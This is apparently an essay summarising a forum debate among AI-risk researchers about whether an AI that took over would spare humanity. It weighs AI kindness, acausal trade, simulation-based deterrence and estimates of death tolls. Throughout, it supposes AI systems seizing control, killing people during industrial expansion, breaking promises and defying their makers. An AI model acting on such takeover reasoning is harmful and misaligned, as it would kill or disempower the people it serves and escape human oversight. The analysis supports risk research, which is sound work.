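Christiano used the word "kindness" in a narrow sense:

kindness = resources an agent spends helping weak agents get what they want / all its resources.

A weak agent is any creature that has wants but no power to insist on them. Being kind to cows, for example, means working out what the cows themselves want and giving them a little of it. Someone who only likes the look of cows in a field isn't being kind in this sense, and might be happier with a better-looking model of a cow. This kindness can be very weak. People kill cows for meat, but Christiano thought they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain.

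He estimated that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness. An AI a thousand times less kind would still devote a billionth of its resources to people, and he thinks sparing them would take about that much at most.

One reason to expect that much is that an AI with many unplanned preferences would have many chances to be kind. Suppose it has a million of them, each with a millionth of its resources behind it, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

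1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If an AI had a million preferences and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be only about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the preferences wouldn't be independent, so a real AI could easily have no kind preferences even if the expected number were ten.

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents. People needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of who owed what, lived mostly among allies, and understood others by imagining being in their place. An AI would share few of them. Christiano read him as giving an alien species perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and an AI almost none.

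Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate things made people kinder, other minds would probably have ten things of their own, and many causes tend to average out. With ten independent causes of similar size, the spread in kindness between species, relative to the average, is about a third of what it would be with one, because it falls with the square root of the number of causes. This makes it less likely that humans are unusually kind.

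He added that some causes of kindness in AIs had no counterpart in evolution. AIs learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. There is also little selection against a tiny amount of kindness, because an agent that gives away a billionth of what it has is hardly any weaker.

Human kindness is fair evidence about whether an AI would be kind, but it is only one observation. One objection is that any species might mistake its own quirks for laws of nature. Christiano thought this would be a good objection to a prediction that AIs will enjoy art, since people raise that subject only because they enjoy art themselves. But any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI was going to kill it, whether or not the species was kind. He thought the arguments against AI kindness could lower its odds to 50 percent or somewhat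 less, but not to nearly zero.

The objection that impressed Christiano most was about timing. Evolution made people kind before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them. An AI is still being trained as it gets smarter, so training could remove any kindness it had learned. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness lowered the AI's score in training, but he agreed that enough training on tasks where it did would eventually remove the kindness. This concession is uncomfortable because developers increasingly train AIs on long tasks scored by results, and nobody has measured how often a little consideration for others lowers the score.

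The arithmetic about a million preferences also applies to nasty ones. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in watching its enemies suffer, or in pushing others around. Christiano accepted that an AI might well want things for people that they would hate, but he expected spite to be much rarer in AIs than in humans because an AI in training gains nothing from it. The commenter suggested that training might reward spite if developers made AIs compete against each other or tried to give them a sense of justice.

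### Caring about the wrong thing

Soares conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving people what they want, "in precisely the right way", people might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in the right way. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and babies have no opinion on that. Adults have opinions, but not very consistent ones. They might approve of each step in a series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected with horror at the start.

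Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website. They want to show how many different aims somebody could describe as caring a little about people, and they don't predict any of these outcomes.

| What the AI wants | What might follow |
|---|---|
| To grant any wish, within a small budget | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity |
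| To meet every desire people now have | A world that also satisfies spite and vengeance |
| To govern by the values of the 2020s | People can never outgrow those values |
| To help all "people", counting most animals | A paradise for nematode worms |

An AI's preferences would also interfere with each other. Many people want to preserve nature, but *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page on the site, points out that few want to preserve the botfly, whose larvae eat through living flesh, exactly as it is. If they had the technology, most people would at least add an anaesthetic. An AI that liked people might similarly edit them, producing a new breed without loneliness, or without music. Soares told Christiano that he wouldn't count a population of improved imitations as survival.

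Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI which is nice 95 percent of the time must be 95 percent nice. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever. They distinguish an AI that has an incomplete set of human values from one that has the complete set but gives it little weight, and they think only the second would set aside a small, pleasant part of the universe for people.

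Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. Most people who want to help someone will try something else if the person hates the help they propose. They don't need a theory of what that person would want after ten thousand years of reflection. He imagined members of a weaker species discussing what humans will do when they arrive. One expects the humans to leave them alone, since killing them brings no benefit and humans seem to care a tiny bit. Another is sure the humans will insist on some transformation as bad as murder. Christiano found the first prediction much more believable, at least if the two species could talk to each other.

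The examples in the table weaken the case that people would live well more than the case that they would survive. In three of the four, people stay alive, at least at first. An AI that wanted to grant wishes would almost certainly notice that nearly everyone wishes not to die, since few human preferences are simpler or more widely shared. An AI would have to care about people in quite an odd way to miss this preference, although one that wanted to perfect people might notice it and still act against it.

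Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random drives would keep and warp people rather than kill them. He put the chance that such drives include some preference about existing creatures at 1 in 1,000 or more, but wasn't sure what he would finally conclude.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might care about existing people, but expected it to stop as it thought harder. People once worried about offending the spirits that made their crops grow, and they stopped worrying because they no longer believed in the spirits, not because they had become crueller. A superintelligence might likewise decide that "what this person wants" was a muddled idea, or that it was kinder to create better minds than to favour the ones that happened to exist. Another participant replied that an AI with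 any kindness would foresee this and steer its thinking away from conclusions that it would now find horrifying. That seems right if the AI can foresee where its thinking will lead, which people often can't.

### How kind people are

Soares doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense, as the argument from human kindness assumes. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that most people with that choice would also rather improve the fish than give them what they wanted. Someone who can easily spare a millionth of a fortune still won't spend it on one cause if a slightly better one is available.

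Spending on nature is one test. Governments and companies put $220 billion into projects such as restoring forests and wetlands in 2023, according to UNEP's *State of finance for nature 2026* (2026), a report by the United Nations Environment Programme. The report recommends spending $571 billion a year by 2030, which IISD's *UNEP report calls for increase in NbS investment to meet global goals* equates to 0.5 percent of world output. World output is therefore about $114 trillion, and the share that went to nature was

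220 billion / 114 trillion ≈ 0.19%.

That is about 1,900 times Christiano's figure of one millionth. Governments also give some legal protection to about 17 percent of the world's land and 8 percent of its seas.

In the same year, however, $7.3 trillion, or 33 times as much, went into activities that harm nature. According to UNEP, the wildlife populations that scientists monitor have shrunk by an average of 73 percent since 1970, which doesn't mean that 73 percent of all wild animals have gone. Of the roughly 170,000 species that scientists have assessed for the Red List, the standard register of species at risk, more than 48,000 are in danger of extinction.

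These losses don't refute Christiano, who claimed only that people will make tiny sacrifices. Most threatened species are in trouble because people want their land for farms, timber or towns, and leaving it alone would mean giving up much more than a billionth of our resources. A better test is a species that people could have saved with very little effort. Australia's gastric-brooding frogs, which raised their young in their stomachs, died out in the 1980s before most people had heard of them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention these frogs to show that people protect pandas and neglect less appealing animals. But people neglect such animals partly because they don't notice them, and a superintelligence would almost certainly notice humanity.

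Conservation spending is also a poor measure of how much people care about what animals want. People restore wetlands largely to prevent floods, and an individual frog gains nothing from the survival of its species. Spending on animal welfare fits Christiano's definition better. A millionth of world output is $114 million a year, and the ASPCA, a single American charity that mostly helps cats, dogs and horses, takes in more than that. So people do seem to pass his test, though largely by looking after the animals they like best.

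People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. One commenter objected that people put far more into "animal wrongs" than into animal rights, so a small amount of kindness tells you little unless you know what else the agent wants. People who care a little about cows may still want beef. An AI would have no comparable reason to farm people unless it found some use for human brains, but the objection still holds in general. An AI's kindness protects people from its indifference, but not from other things it wants to do with them.

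### A share of everything or a price in stars

Caring slightly about something doesn't necessarily mean spending even a small share of your resources on it. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes about deaths after a takeover gave the example of buying fruit. If a peach is worth $5 to you and an apple 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than filling 1 percent of your basket with apples.

Some goals do produce a fixed share. Let x be the resources the AI keeps for its other goals, y the resources it spends on people, and W the total. One kind of AI has the goal

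V = (1 − k) × ln x + k × ln y, with x + y = W.

The superintelligence does best by spending a fixed fraction k of its resources on people. If k is a billionth, people get a billionth of its resources however rich it becomes.

Another kind of AI wants as much as possible of something and also puts a fixed value on people's survival, so it spares them only if that value is greater than what it would lose by sparing them. A delay of one month would put about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 60 billion stars, out of reach. This AI would accept the delay only if it valued each of the 8 billion people alive at more than about eight stars. If it valued them less, it could kill everyone to avoid the delay, even though it preferred a world with people to the same world without them.

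Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, answered that he meant the first kind of caring, in which an agent would still spend the same share after learning it was far richer than it had thought. People often care like this. He pointed out that even fairly committed utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored absolute amounts would be worse at many other things.

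The objection doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument, because an AI can count galaxies accurately without valuing twice as many galaxies twice as much. But it does mean that a small amount of care would be enough only if it took the form of a share of the AI's resources for people, or of a rule such as not killing those who are already there. Neither is strange, but both are more specific than a slight preference that people exist.

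Greenblatt thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that an AI would intend to spare people and never get round to it. He noted that people and organisations hardly ever do a good job on a tiny priority unrelated to their main work, even if it would take almost no effort.

### Whether the kindness would last

The AI that takes over may not stay in charge. AIs will design other AIs, which will design more, and the ones best at seizing resources will spread. One participant in the debate argued that this would weaken small concerns in particular. On his account, people survive only if the early AIs have some kindness and AIs learn to make binding agreements with each other before many generations have passed.

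Christiano's answer was that the pressure against tiny amounts is itself tiny. If a kind AI grows more slowly than its rivals by a fraction s in each generation, then after n generations its size relative to theirs is

(1 − s)^n.

If s is a billionth, a kind AI would still have 99.9 percent of its relative size after a million generations, but if s is 1 percent, it would have only 37 percent after a hundred. The outcome therefore depends on how much kindness slows the AI down during the competition. An AI loses only a billionth if it can spread its sacrifice over the whole future, but it can lose far more if it stops building for a month in the middle of a race.

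A patient AI might avoid the problem by competing as hard as any other and being kind afterwards. If it cares mainly about having power in the long run, and a little about being kind, it can do whatever a ruthless agent would do in the short run. Its kindness would survive the race, but may come too late for people who needed protection during it. If the AIs heated the oceans to keep up with each other, somebody would have to build shelters in time, and that might take more than the billionth of its resources that an AI was willing to spend on people.

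Careless copying could threaten a small amount of care for people as much as competition could. If each new AI had a 1 percent chance of losing a small preference that nobody was checking for, the preference would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred generations. An AI that wanted its successors to share its goals would copy those goals more carefully than that. But developers can't yet copy values reliably from one model to the next, and the first AIs to build successors may not be much better at it. One commenter thought competition might preserve some kindness by accident, because competing AIs would have less time to remove leftover values than AIs that had settled their differences.

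### What current models seem to value

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer, including how they weigh human lives. The usual method is to ask a model to choose between two outcomes, many thousands of times, and then fit numbers to its choices. In the version that Ren and colleagues used in 2026, each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for the model being inconsistent. The chance that the model picks A over B is

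Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If A is worth 1 more than B on average and both have a spread of 1, the model picks A about 76 percent of the time.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices to work out exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, it fitted a curve

value of N lives = a × ln N + b,

and then found how many lives in one group a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Nobody had set out to teach it any of this.

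The result is evidence against complete indifference, since the model put a positive value on human lives everywhere. But it also supports Soares's warning that a model may care about people in a way that nobody intended.

If a superintelligence had curves of this shape for everything it wanted, it would behave like the AI that spends a fixed share of its resources on people. That would support Greenblatt's argument, but it might not protect most people. On such a curve, 400 million lives are worth 87 percent as much as 8 billion, so an AI that valued lives this way would lose little by keeping only a twentieth of humanity.

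But the curves are a weak basis for forecasts. Researchers chose their shape because it fitted the answers, and the exchange rates are very sensitive to small errors. If a is 0.1, a gap of only 0.2 between the curves for two groups makes one life in the first group equal to 7.4 in the second. The questions were also hypothetical, so a model could express concern for strangers without giving anything up.

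Ren and colleagues tried to get closer to experience. They put models through many kinds of conversation, from dull clerical work to users in distress, and measured which ones the models seemed to like. They studied the wellbeing of models, not people, but their results are a useful check on the method. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.47, across 42 models, between what the models said about their own state and what they chose when comparing past conversations. One measure accounted for only about 22 percent of the variation in the other. The two agreed better in larger and more capable models, which suggests that the preferences become more definite as models improve.

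Even a definite preference for saving people might not last through a long project. The commenter with the peaches pointed out that a model which picks "save the people" in answer to a quick question may have many chances to choose differently while carrying out a plan. If it stuck to its choice 90 percent of the time at each of twenty steps, it would stick to it through the whole plan only about 12 percent of the time. A test of whether models care about people would therefore have to give them a long task in which protecting somebody took real effort and they thought nobody was watching.

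### The odds after a takeover

Greenblatt has given the most detailed estimate of how many people would die. All his figures assume that AIs have already taken over. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and they are best used to see which guesses most affect the estimate.

He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it.

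1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that a small reason isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are locked in a race or never act on it.
3. The chance that a small reason exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent, or about 70.
4. There is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care a good deal more, by more than a thousandth of their resources. This lowers the 20 percent in step 2 to about 15, and raises the result to about 72 percent.

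Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. Allowing for that, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds the risk of people dying in other ways.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
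| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Kills about 25% of people on average, including the cases of extinction |

Redwood Research's notes put the total chance of extinction at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, so expected deaths are around half of humanity. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them against their will into someone very different, so his total already includes some of the fates that worry Soares.

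The 85 percent in step 1 is not an estimate of kindness. It includes the chance that somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would pay the AI to keep people alive. In the comments, Greenblatt later put the chance of enough care for people's own sake at 35 percent and the chance of enough outside payment at 75 percent, though the second figure assumes that AIs take such deals seriously and that nobody pays more for something worse. If the two were independent, the chance of having at least one would be

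1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%,

almost exactly his original figure. He also says that they are correlated, which would make the true figure lower. Elsewhere in the same discussion he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50 percent, so even his own guess isn't very stable.

The next table uses different figures for step 1 and keeps Greenblatt's other guesses the same. It assumes that extinction is certain if the AIs have no reason to spare people.

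| Chance of some reason to spare people | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's figure) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 35% (his later figure for care alone) | 68% | 79% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |

The first row is slightly below his 25 percent estimate for extinction because he rounds. No other guess matters as much. If a small reason were twice as likely to be insufficient, expected deaths would rise by less than ten percentage points. If the takeover killed half of humanity on average instead of a quarter, expected deaths would rise to about two-thirds, but the chance of extinction would hardly change.

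Greenblatt disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost entirely over this one figure. Yudkowsky thinks that kindness in an AI is close to impossible. Soares told Christiano that he expected people to end up dead, leaving aside any purchases by distant aliens, but wasn't sure whether he would go above 90 percent. Both positions belong near the bottom of the table. One reader of Greenblatt's notes reached a similar position by similar reasoning, giving a 1 percent chance that AIs would care because of their training and 10 to 15 percent for all reasons together. That reader argued that making an AI really care about people at all would require shaping its values so successfully that it wouldn't take over. Greenblatt answers this kind of argument by saying that ordinary commercial training could easily produce a little care, even if nobody had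 solved the larger problem.

John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt in a different way. In 2026 he gave these odds for a world with superintelligence, whether or not it takes over.

- There is a 29 percent chance that everyone dies, or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo.
- There is an 8 percent chance that more than 1 percent but less than 99 percent of people die.
- There is a 63 percent chance that less than 1 percent die.

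He added that expected deaths given a takeover come to about 89 percent. It would be a mistake to compare his 29 percent with Greenblatt's 25, because Greenblatt assumes a takeover and Levin's 29 percent doesn't. The 89 percent seems to come from treating the first two cases as the takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the second, then

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%.

On that reading, extinction or near-extinction follows 29 out of 37 takeovers, or 78 percent. But the calculation excludes takeovers in which almost nobody dies. If 29 of the 63 points in the last case were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 50 percent, matching Greenblatt's figure. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether an AI could take control of the world and leave nearly everyone alive.

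Levin thinks outcomes in between are unlikely. He argues that people would fight back as the oceans heated up, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill everyone. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit losses until they fail, and then deaths rise very suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He also doubts that the AI would be calmly rational, since current models often defy people when they have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona.

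The crash comparison is reasonable, but it concerns the spread of outcomes, not the average death toll. If every partial disaster in Greenblatt's estimate became a gamble between no deaths and extinction, expected deaths would stay at 50 percent, while the chance of extinction would double to 50 percent. Levin's figure of 89 percent also requires peaceful takeovers to be rare. Greenblatt thinks they might not be, partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Several readers objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI might not.

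Greenblatt has revised his own estimates substantially. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that it would kill everyone. Together these make extinction about 33 percent likely after a takeover. He later lowered the first figure to 20 percent. After writing the notes, he became more pessimistic again about industrial expansion and raised his estimate of the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent. He has thought about the subject for years and his estimates still shift this much, which suggests that none of these percentages is very reliable.

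Greenblatt and Levin agree that the answer shouldn't change what most people do about AI, since a takeover would be a disaster whether it killed 25 percent of people or 90 percent. Christiano likewise thought that raising the chance of death from 50 percent to nearly 100 added little to the case for avoiding a takeover. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who hear that a takeover has an even chance of killing them, and would otherwise leave them with long and happy lives, might prefer that gamble to the certainty of dying of old age.

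## Whether outsiders might pay an AI to keep people alive

A farmer who doesn't care about orchids may still leave a corner of a field unploughed if a botanical society pays rent for it. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to people could keep them alive because someone else offered it something in return. Sparing people would probably take such a small share of the AI's resources that a very small offer could be enough.

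People could not pay an AI to keep them alive after a takeover, because they would have nothing left to pay with. They also could not hold it to an earlier bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking it. The payer has to be someone the AI doesn't control, perhaps aliens it meets one day, a civilisation it never meets but can reason about, or the makers of a simulation it is living in.

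### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spreads through space may meet another civilisation, and some of its members might pay for surviving humans. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. One reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want people in a zoo. The best answer is that there may be very many aliens, so a few could want people even if the average alien didn't.

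Any sale would be far in the future. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light years away, since one would probably have reached Earth already if they were more common. If that civilisation and the AI both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by even 0.001 percent a year would give almost no weight to a payment that distant. A patient AI could wait, but it would have little reason to keep people alive on Earth for 50 million years, because it could store a scan of everyone in 130 grams of diamond and sell the same scans to every buyer.

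One reader of Redwood Research's notes doubted that many aliens would pay, because they would have to be kind in an unusual way and mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for it. That reader gave all kinds of trade with aliens a 5 to 10 percent chance of saving people. Greenblatt thought it unlikely but possible that an outsider would pay an AI to harm people, as a threat against those who cared about them.

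Aliens might also judge an AI by how it had treated its makers. The AI couldn't be sure how they would respond, and a stronger neighbour that thought it treacherous might take far more than a billionth of its resources. But sparing people would be weak evidence of good character, because a treacherous AI could do it just as easily. Killing them might be stronger evidence of bad character, if most AIs spared their makers. Even then, the AI could say that its makers had wiped themselves out, and that might be hard to disprove after 50 million years. The neighbours might also be AIs that had killed their own makers.

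### Trading without contact

Suppose Anna and Ben live in separate valleys and can't send each other anything, even a message. Ben wants as many plum trees as possible to exist, wherever they are, and would like to replace his one old pear tree with a plum tree. Anna loves old pear trees and would plant ten plum trees in her own valley to save his. Each has read a very thorough biography of the other.

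Anna plants her ten plums only if she predicts that Ben will spare the pear tree, and Ben works out that this is her policy. If her predictions are right with probability q, sparing the tree leads to more plums on average when

10q > 1 + 10(1 − q),

which means that q has to be above 55 percent. If Anna is a better judge of Ben than that, he should leave the tree alone, and she should plant the plums. An exchange like this, between parties who can't affect each other but can predict each other, is called acausal trade.

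Many people resist this because Ben can't change what Anna has already planted. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, Ben should fell the tree. Under other theories, he should take into account that Anna's prediction depends on how he makes decisions. The usual example is a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he could leave without paying. Soares says he would pay, because when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

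In the AI version of this example, Ben is an AI that has taken over and wants paperclips, and Anna is a human civilisation whose own superintelligence stayed on its side. Such a civilisation may exist if the universe is large enough, or if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and history keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. The successful humans could turn some of their planets into paperclips for an AI that spared the humans in another branch.

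This works only if the AI wants paperclips to exist in places it will never see. Timing is also a problem. Greenblatt pointed out in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an AI would have to make its biggest sacrifices during and just after the takeover, when it might still be bad at predicting what distant civilisations would do. If the AI's choice couldn't depend on what those civilisations would do, they would have no reason to pay for it.

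### What the offer would be worth

An AI that values resources equally wherever they are should accept the offer if

m × f × t > c.

Here m is the resources of civilisations that kept control of their AIs, divided by the resources of AIs that took over, and f is the fraction of their resources that those civilisations pay. The AI's confidence that it will be paid if and only if it spares people is t, and c is the fraction of its own resources that it gives up.

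Suppose the successful civilisations offer a millionth of their resources for people left alive on Earth. Matolcsi would give ten planets for that but only two for people kept as uploads, so suppose the offer for uploads is a fifth as large. Suppose also that t is 10 percent. Leaving people on Earth delays the AI by a month, which loses it 15 trillionths of its resources, while uploading everyone uses one trillionth. The table shows the payment minus what the AI loses or spends, in trillionths of its resources.

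| Value of m | Leave people on Earth | Keep only uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 − 15 = 985 | 200 − 1 = 199 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 − 15 = −14.9 | 0.02 − 1 = −0.98 |

Greenblatt used figures like those in the top row, with evolved life controlling 1 percent of all resources and spending a millionth of that on saving others. The offer stops protecting people on Earth when m falls below about 1 in 6,700. At 1 in 10,000, the payment covers the scanning but not a month's delay, so the AI would upload everyone. At 1 in a million, it would neither delay nor upload anyone.

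### Soares's objections

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that clever decision theory would not make an AI generous. When readers suggested that other branches might help, he doubted that the branches where humanity succeeded would have enough resources to do so. Someone may give humanity a 20 percent chance of success only because they don't know the outcome, which may be the same in almost every branch. Their estimate therefore doesn't imply that 20 percent of branches succeed.

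If success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, there would be about 4 × 10^22 failed branches for each successful one. If the successful branch had 10^21 stars and gave them all away, the AI in each failed branch would get about a fortieth of a star. That would easily make up for leaving Earth its sunlight, but not for a month's delay, which would put billions of stars out of the AI's reach.

Matolcsi replied that the payers needn't have split from us recently. A civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago might still want to help, and far more of those may have succeeded. Soares agreed that 75 coin flips could change a great deal over 50 years, because different people would be born. But he said that the further back the split, the more doomed populations the successful branches would have to consider, and the less reason they would have to choose ours. He also explained that 75 was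 the number of flips at which the branches could no longer afford to pay a star, not his estimate of humanity's position.

Greenblatt and Matolcsi also used Soares's own career to argue against him. Whether a particular researcher is born depends partly on quantum chance, so if Soares's existence lowers the risk of a takeover by even 1 in 10 billion, success can't be as unlikely as winning 75 coin flips in a row. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't make the trade viable. If m were 1 in 10 billion and the AI's confidence were still 10 percent, successful civilisations could offer everything they had and still not compensate the AI for a month's delay.

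Greenblatt's better answer relies on help from other species. If three inhabited planets each had a 50 percent chance of losing control to their own AI, they could agree, before knowing the outcome, that any survivor would use a thousandth of its resources to save the others. If their fates are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in eight, so the agreement would raise each species' chance of survival from 50 to 87.5 percent.

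Soares compared this to asking people to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. Competent species could work out that they were competent and leave the pool. Greenblatt replied that species would do better to join before finding out how competent they were. Neither settled how closely the planets' failures would be linked. If controlling a superintelligence is too hard for any evolved creature, all three planets fail and the agreement saves nobody.

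Soares also thought rich survivors would find better uses for their resources. He guessed they could get more than twice as much fun out of one big universe as out of two small ones, so they would lose by giving any away. Habryka added that they could build a new Earth at home instead of saving one elsewhere.

Matolcsi answered that many people would clearly rather save a doomed Earth than own a few more planets, and that not everyone has to agree. He estimated that a year's delay would lose an AI no more than a hundred-millionth of its resources, including any territory aliens might take in the meantime. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, the shares of 80 people would be enough to make up for that loss.

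Matolcsi wanted to commit now because he feared that after a million safe years he would no longer see the point. One reader compared this to a child promising to spend all his money as an adult on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on them. That seems plausible, but an AI deciding whether to spare people would have to rely on such a promise being kept.

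AIs in other failed branches might also outbid the humans. For example, an AI that wants staples might offer to make two planets of paperclips in its own branch if an AI in another branch makes one planet of staples. Matolcsi expected few of these AIs to want Earth in particular, whereas some humans would give far more than a planet's worth of resources for it.

Successful humans would also have to guess what each AI wanted, which might be giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips. Matolcsi suggested that they pick a possible AI at random and pay that one. If many branches did this, and picked each kind of AI about as often as it really took over, every kind would be paid in proportion. Soares objected that they would mostly pick AIs that had never existed, but he withdrew the objection after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet about it.

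Even then, Soares thought people should expect "some weird shit" if they survived at all, because friendly buyers would be a small minority. He thought the trade amounted to a sale to aliens and was easier to think about that way. Greenblatt was more hopeful, and argued in Redwood Research's notes that outside payment could be enough even if only a tiny fraction of civilisations spent a meaningful share of their resources on it.

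### An AI that may be taking a test

The AI may also suspect that its world is a simulation and that someone is watching it. According to Matolcsi, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list in 2007 that this suspicion could be used to protect people, and Bostrom later discussed the idea briefly in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi's own plan would be carried out by a future human civilisation that has succeeded with AI.

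1. The civilisation runs many simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence, detailed enough to fool a young AI.
2. In some of them, an AI takes over.
3. To pass, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and then alter itself so that it can never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
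5. If it passes, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

A real AI would face the same choice without knowing it was real. It might later become confident that nobody was testing it, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm people.

Matolcsi illustrated the reasoning with two AIs, one real and one simulated, neither of which can tell which it is. The simulated AI gets ten real planets if it gives up a simulated one, while the real AI gives up a planet and gets nothing. Each has an even chance of being either, so giving up the planet is worth

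½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 planets

on average. Both should do it, and the real AI's people survive.

Soares objected that the number of simulations doesn't matter if the AI cares about the world outside its own experience. A thousand simulated copies don't add any paperclips to the universe, so such an AI would consider only the total payment, as in the calculation above. Matolcsi largely agreed, but thought that the first AI to take over might reason less rigorously, and that a high chance of being in a simulation might sway it even if an argument about distant trade would not. An AI that cared only about its own survival might be even easier to persuade, because one more planet would be worth little to it and failing the test might mean being switched off.

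The simulators might also want something other than kindness to people, and Soares saw no particular reason why they should reward an AI for it. Matolcsi thought the descendants of a civilisation like ours were the most likely to simulate this moment in history, and that many of them would want to protect people. One reader asked whether humans should then be kinder to crows, in case the crows' descendants were running the simulation. Matolcsi replied that no crow had ever hoped its descendants would offer such a reward, whereas some humans who lived through the arrival of superintelligence would remember wanting that.

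An AI that had taken over could also run its own simulations, in which AIs that ignored people did well. Another reader thought it could easily run more of them than humans could. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations would take relatively few resources, but that to persuade its younger self, the AI would also have to beat the humans' offer of planets.

Matolcsi was less sure that an AI would take any of this seriously. It could be like people who are shrewd at politics but would laugh at the idea that they live in a simulation. The plan also wouldn't do much to protect people during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI that could improve its chance of gaining control of the universe by using nuclear weapons.

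### Buyers who would accept a copy

These buyers may not need people to stay alive on Earth. Aliens might be content with scans, and even Matolcsi, who wants people left physically alive, would pay something for uploads if he were convinced that they had experiences like ours. An AI would then compare the offers for living people and for scans or uploads, as in the table, and take the better one.

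Buyers might be able to get the people they want without paying the AI. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares suggested that a distant civilisation could simulate people who were about to die, take the copies out of the simulation and give them somewhere to live. The AI on Earth would then earn nothing by keeping the originals alive.

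## What life would be like for people who were spared

Even if the explanations so far are right, they show only that some people would stay alive. Who survived, and in what conditions, would depend on whether the AI wanted people to study, wanted workers, or saw no point in clearing people off their land. The table covers each reason separately, assuming the AI has already taken over.

| Reason | How many people survive | How free they are | What could end it |
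|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | None (an archive) to millions (a reserve) | Not at all in a laboratory, fairly free in a reserve | The AI learns enough or loses interest |
| Usefulness | Tens of millions at first, then fewer | Free where it doesn't slow the work | A machine does the job with fewer resources |
| Cheapness | As many as the leftover land can feed | Free day to day, but unable to leave | The AI finds a use for the land |
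| Slight care | Perhaps everyone | Free within limits the AI chooses | The AI's values change, or its successors don't share them |

### Reserves, farms and leftovers

A curious AI could manage with very few people, unless it was curious about civilisation. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding and 500 to go on adapting. A few thousand people couldn't keep 7,000 languages in use or run a stock exchange, so an AI studying civilisation would need millions.

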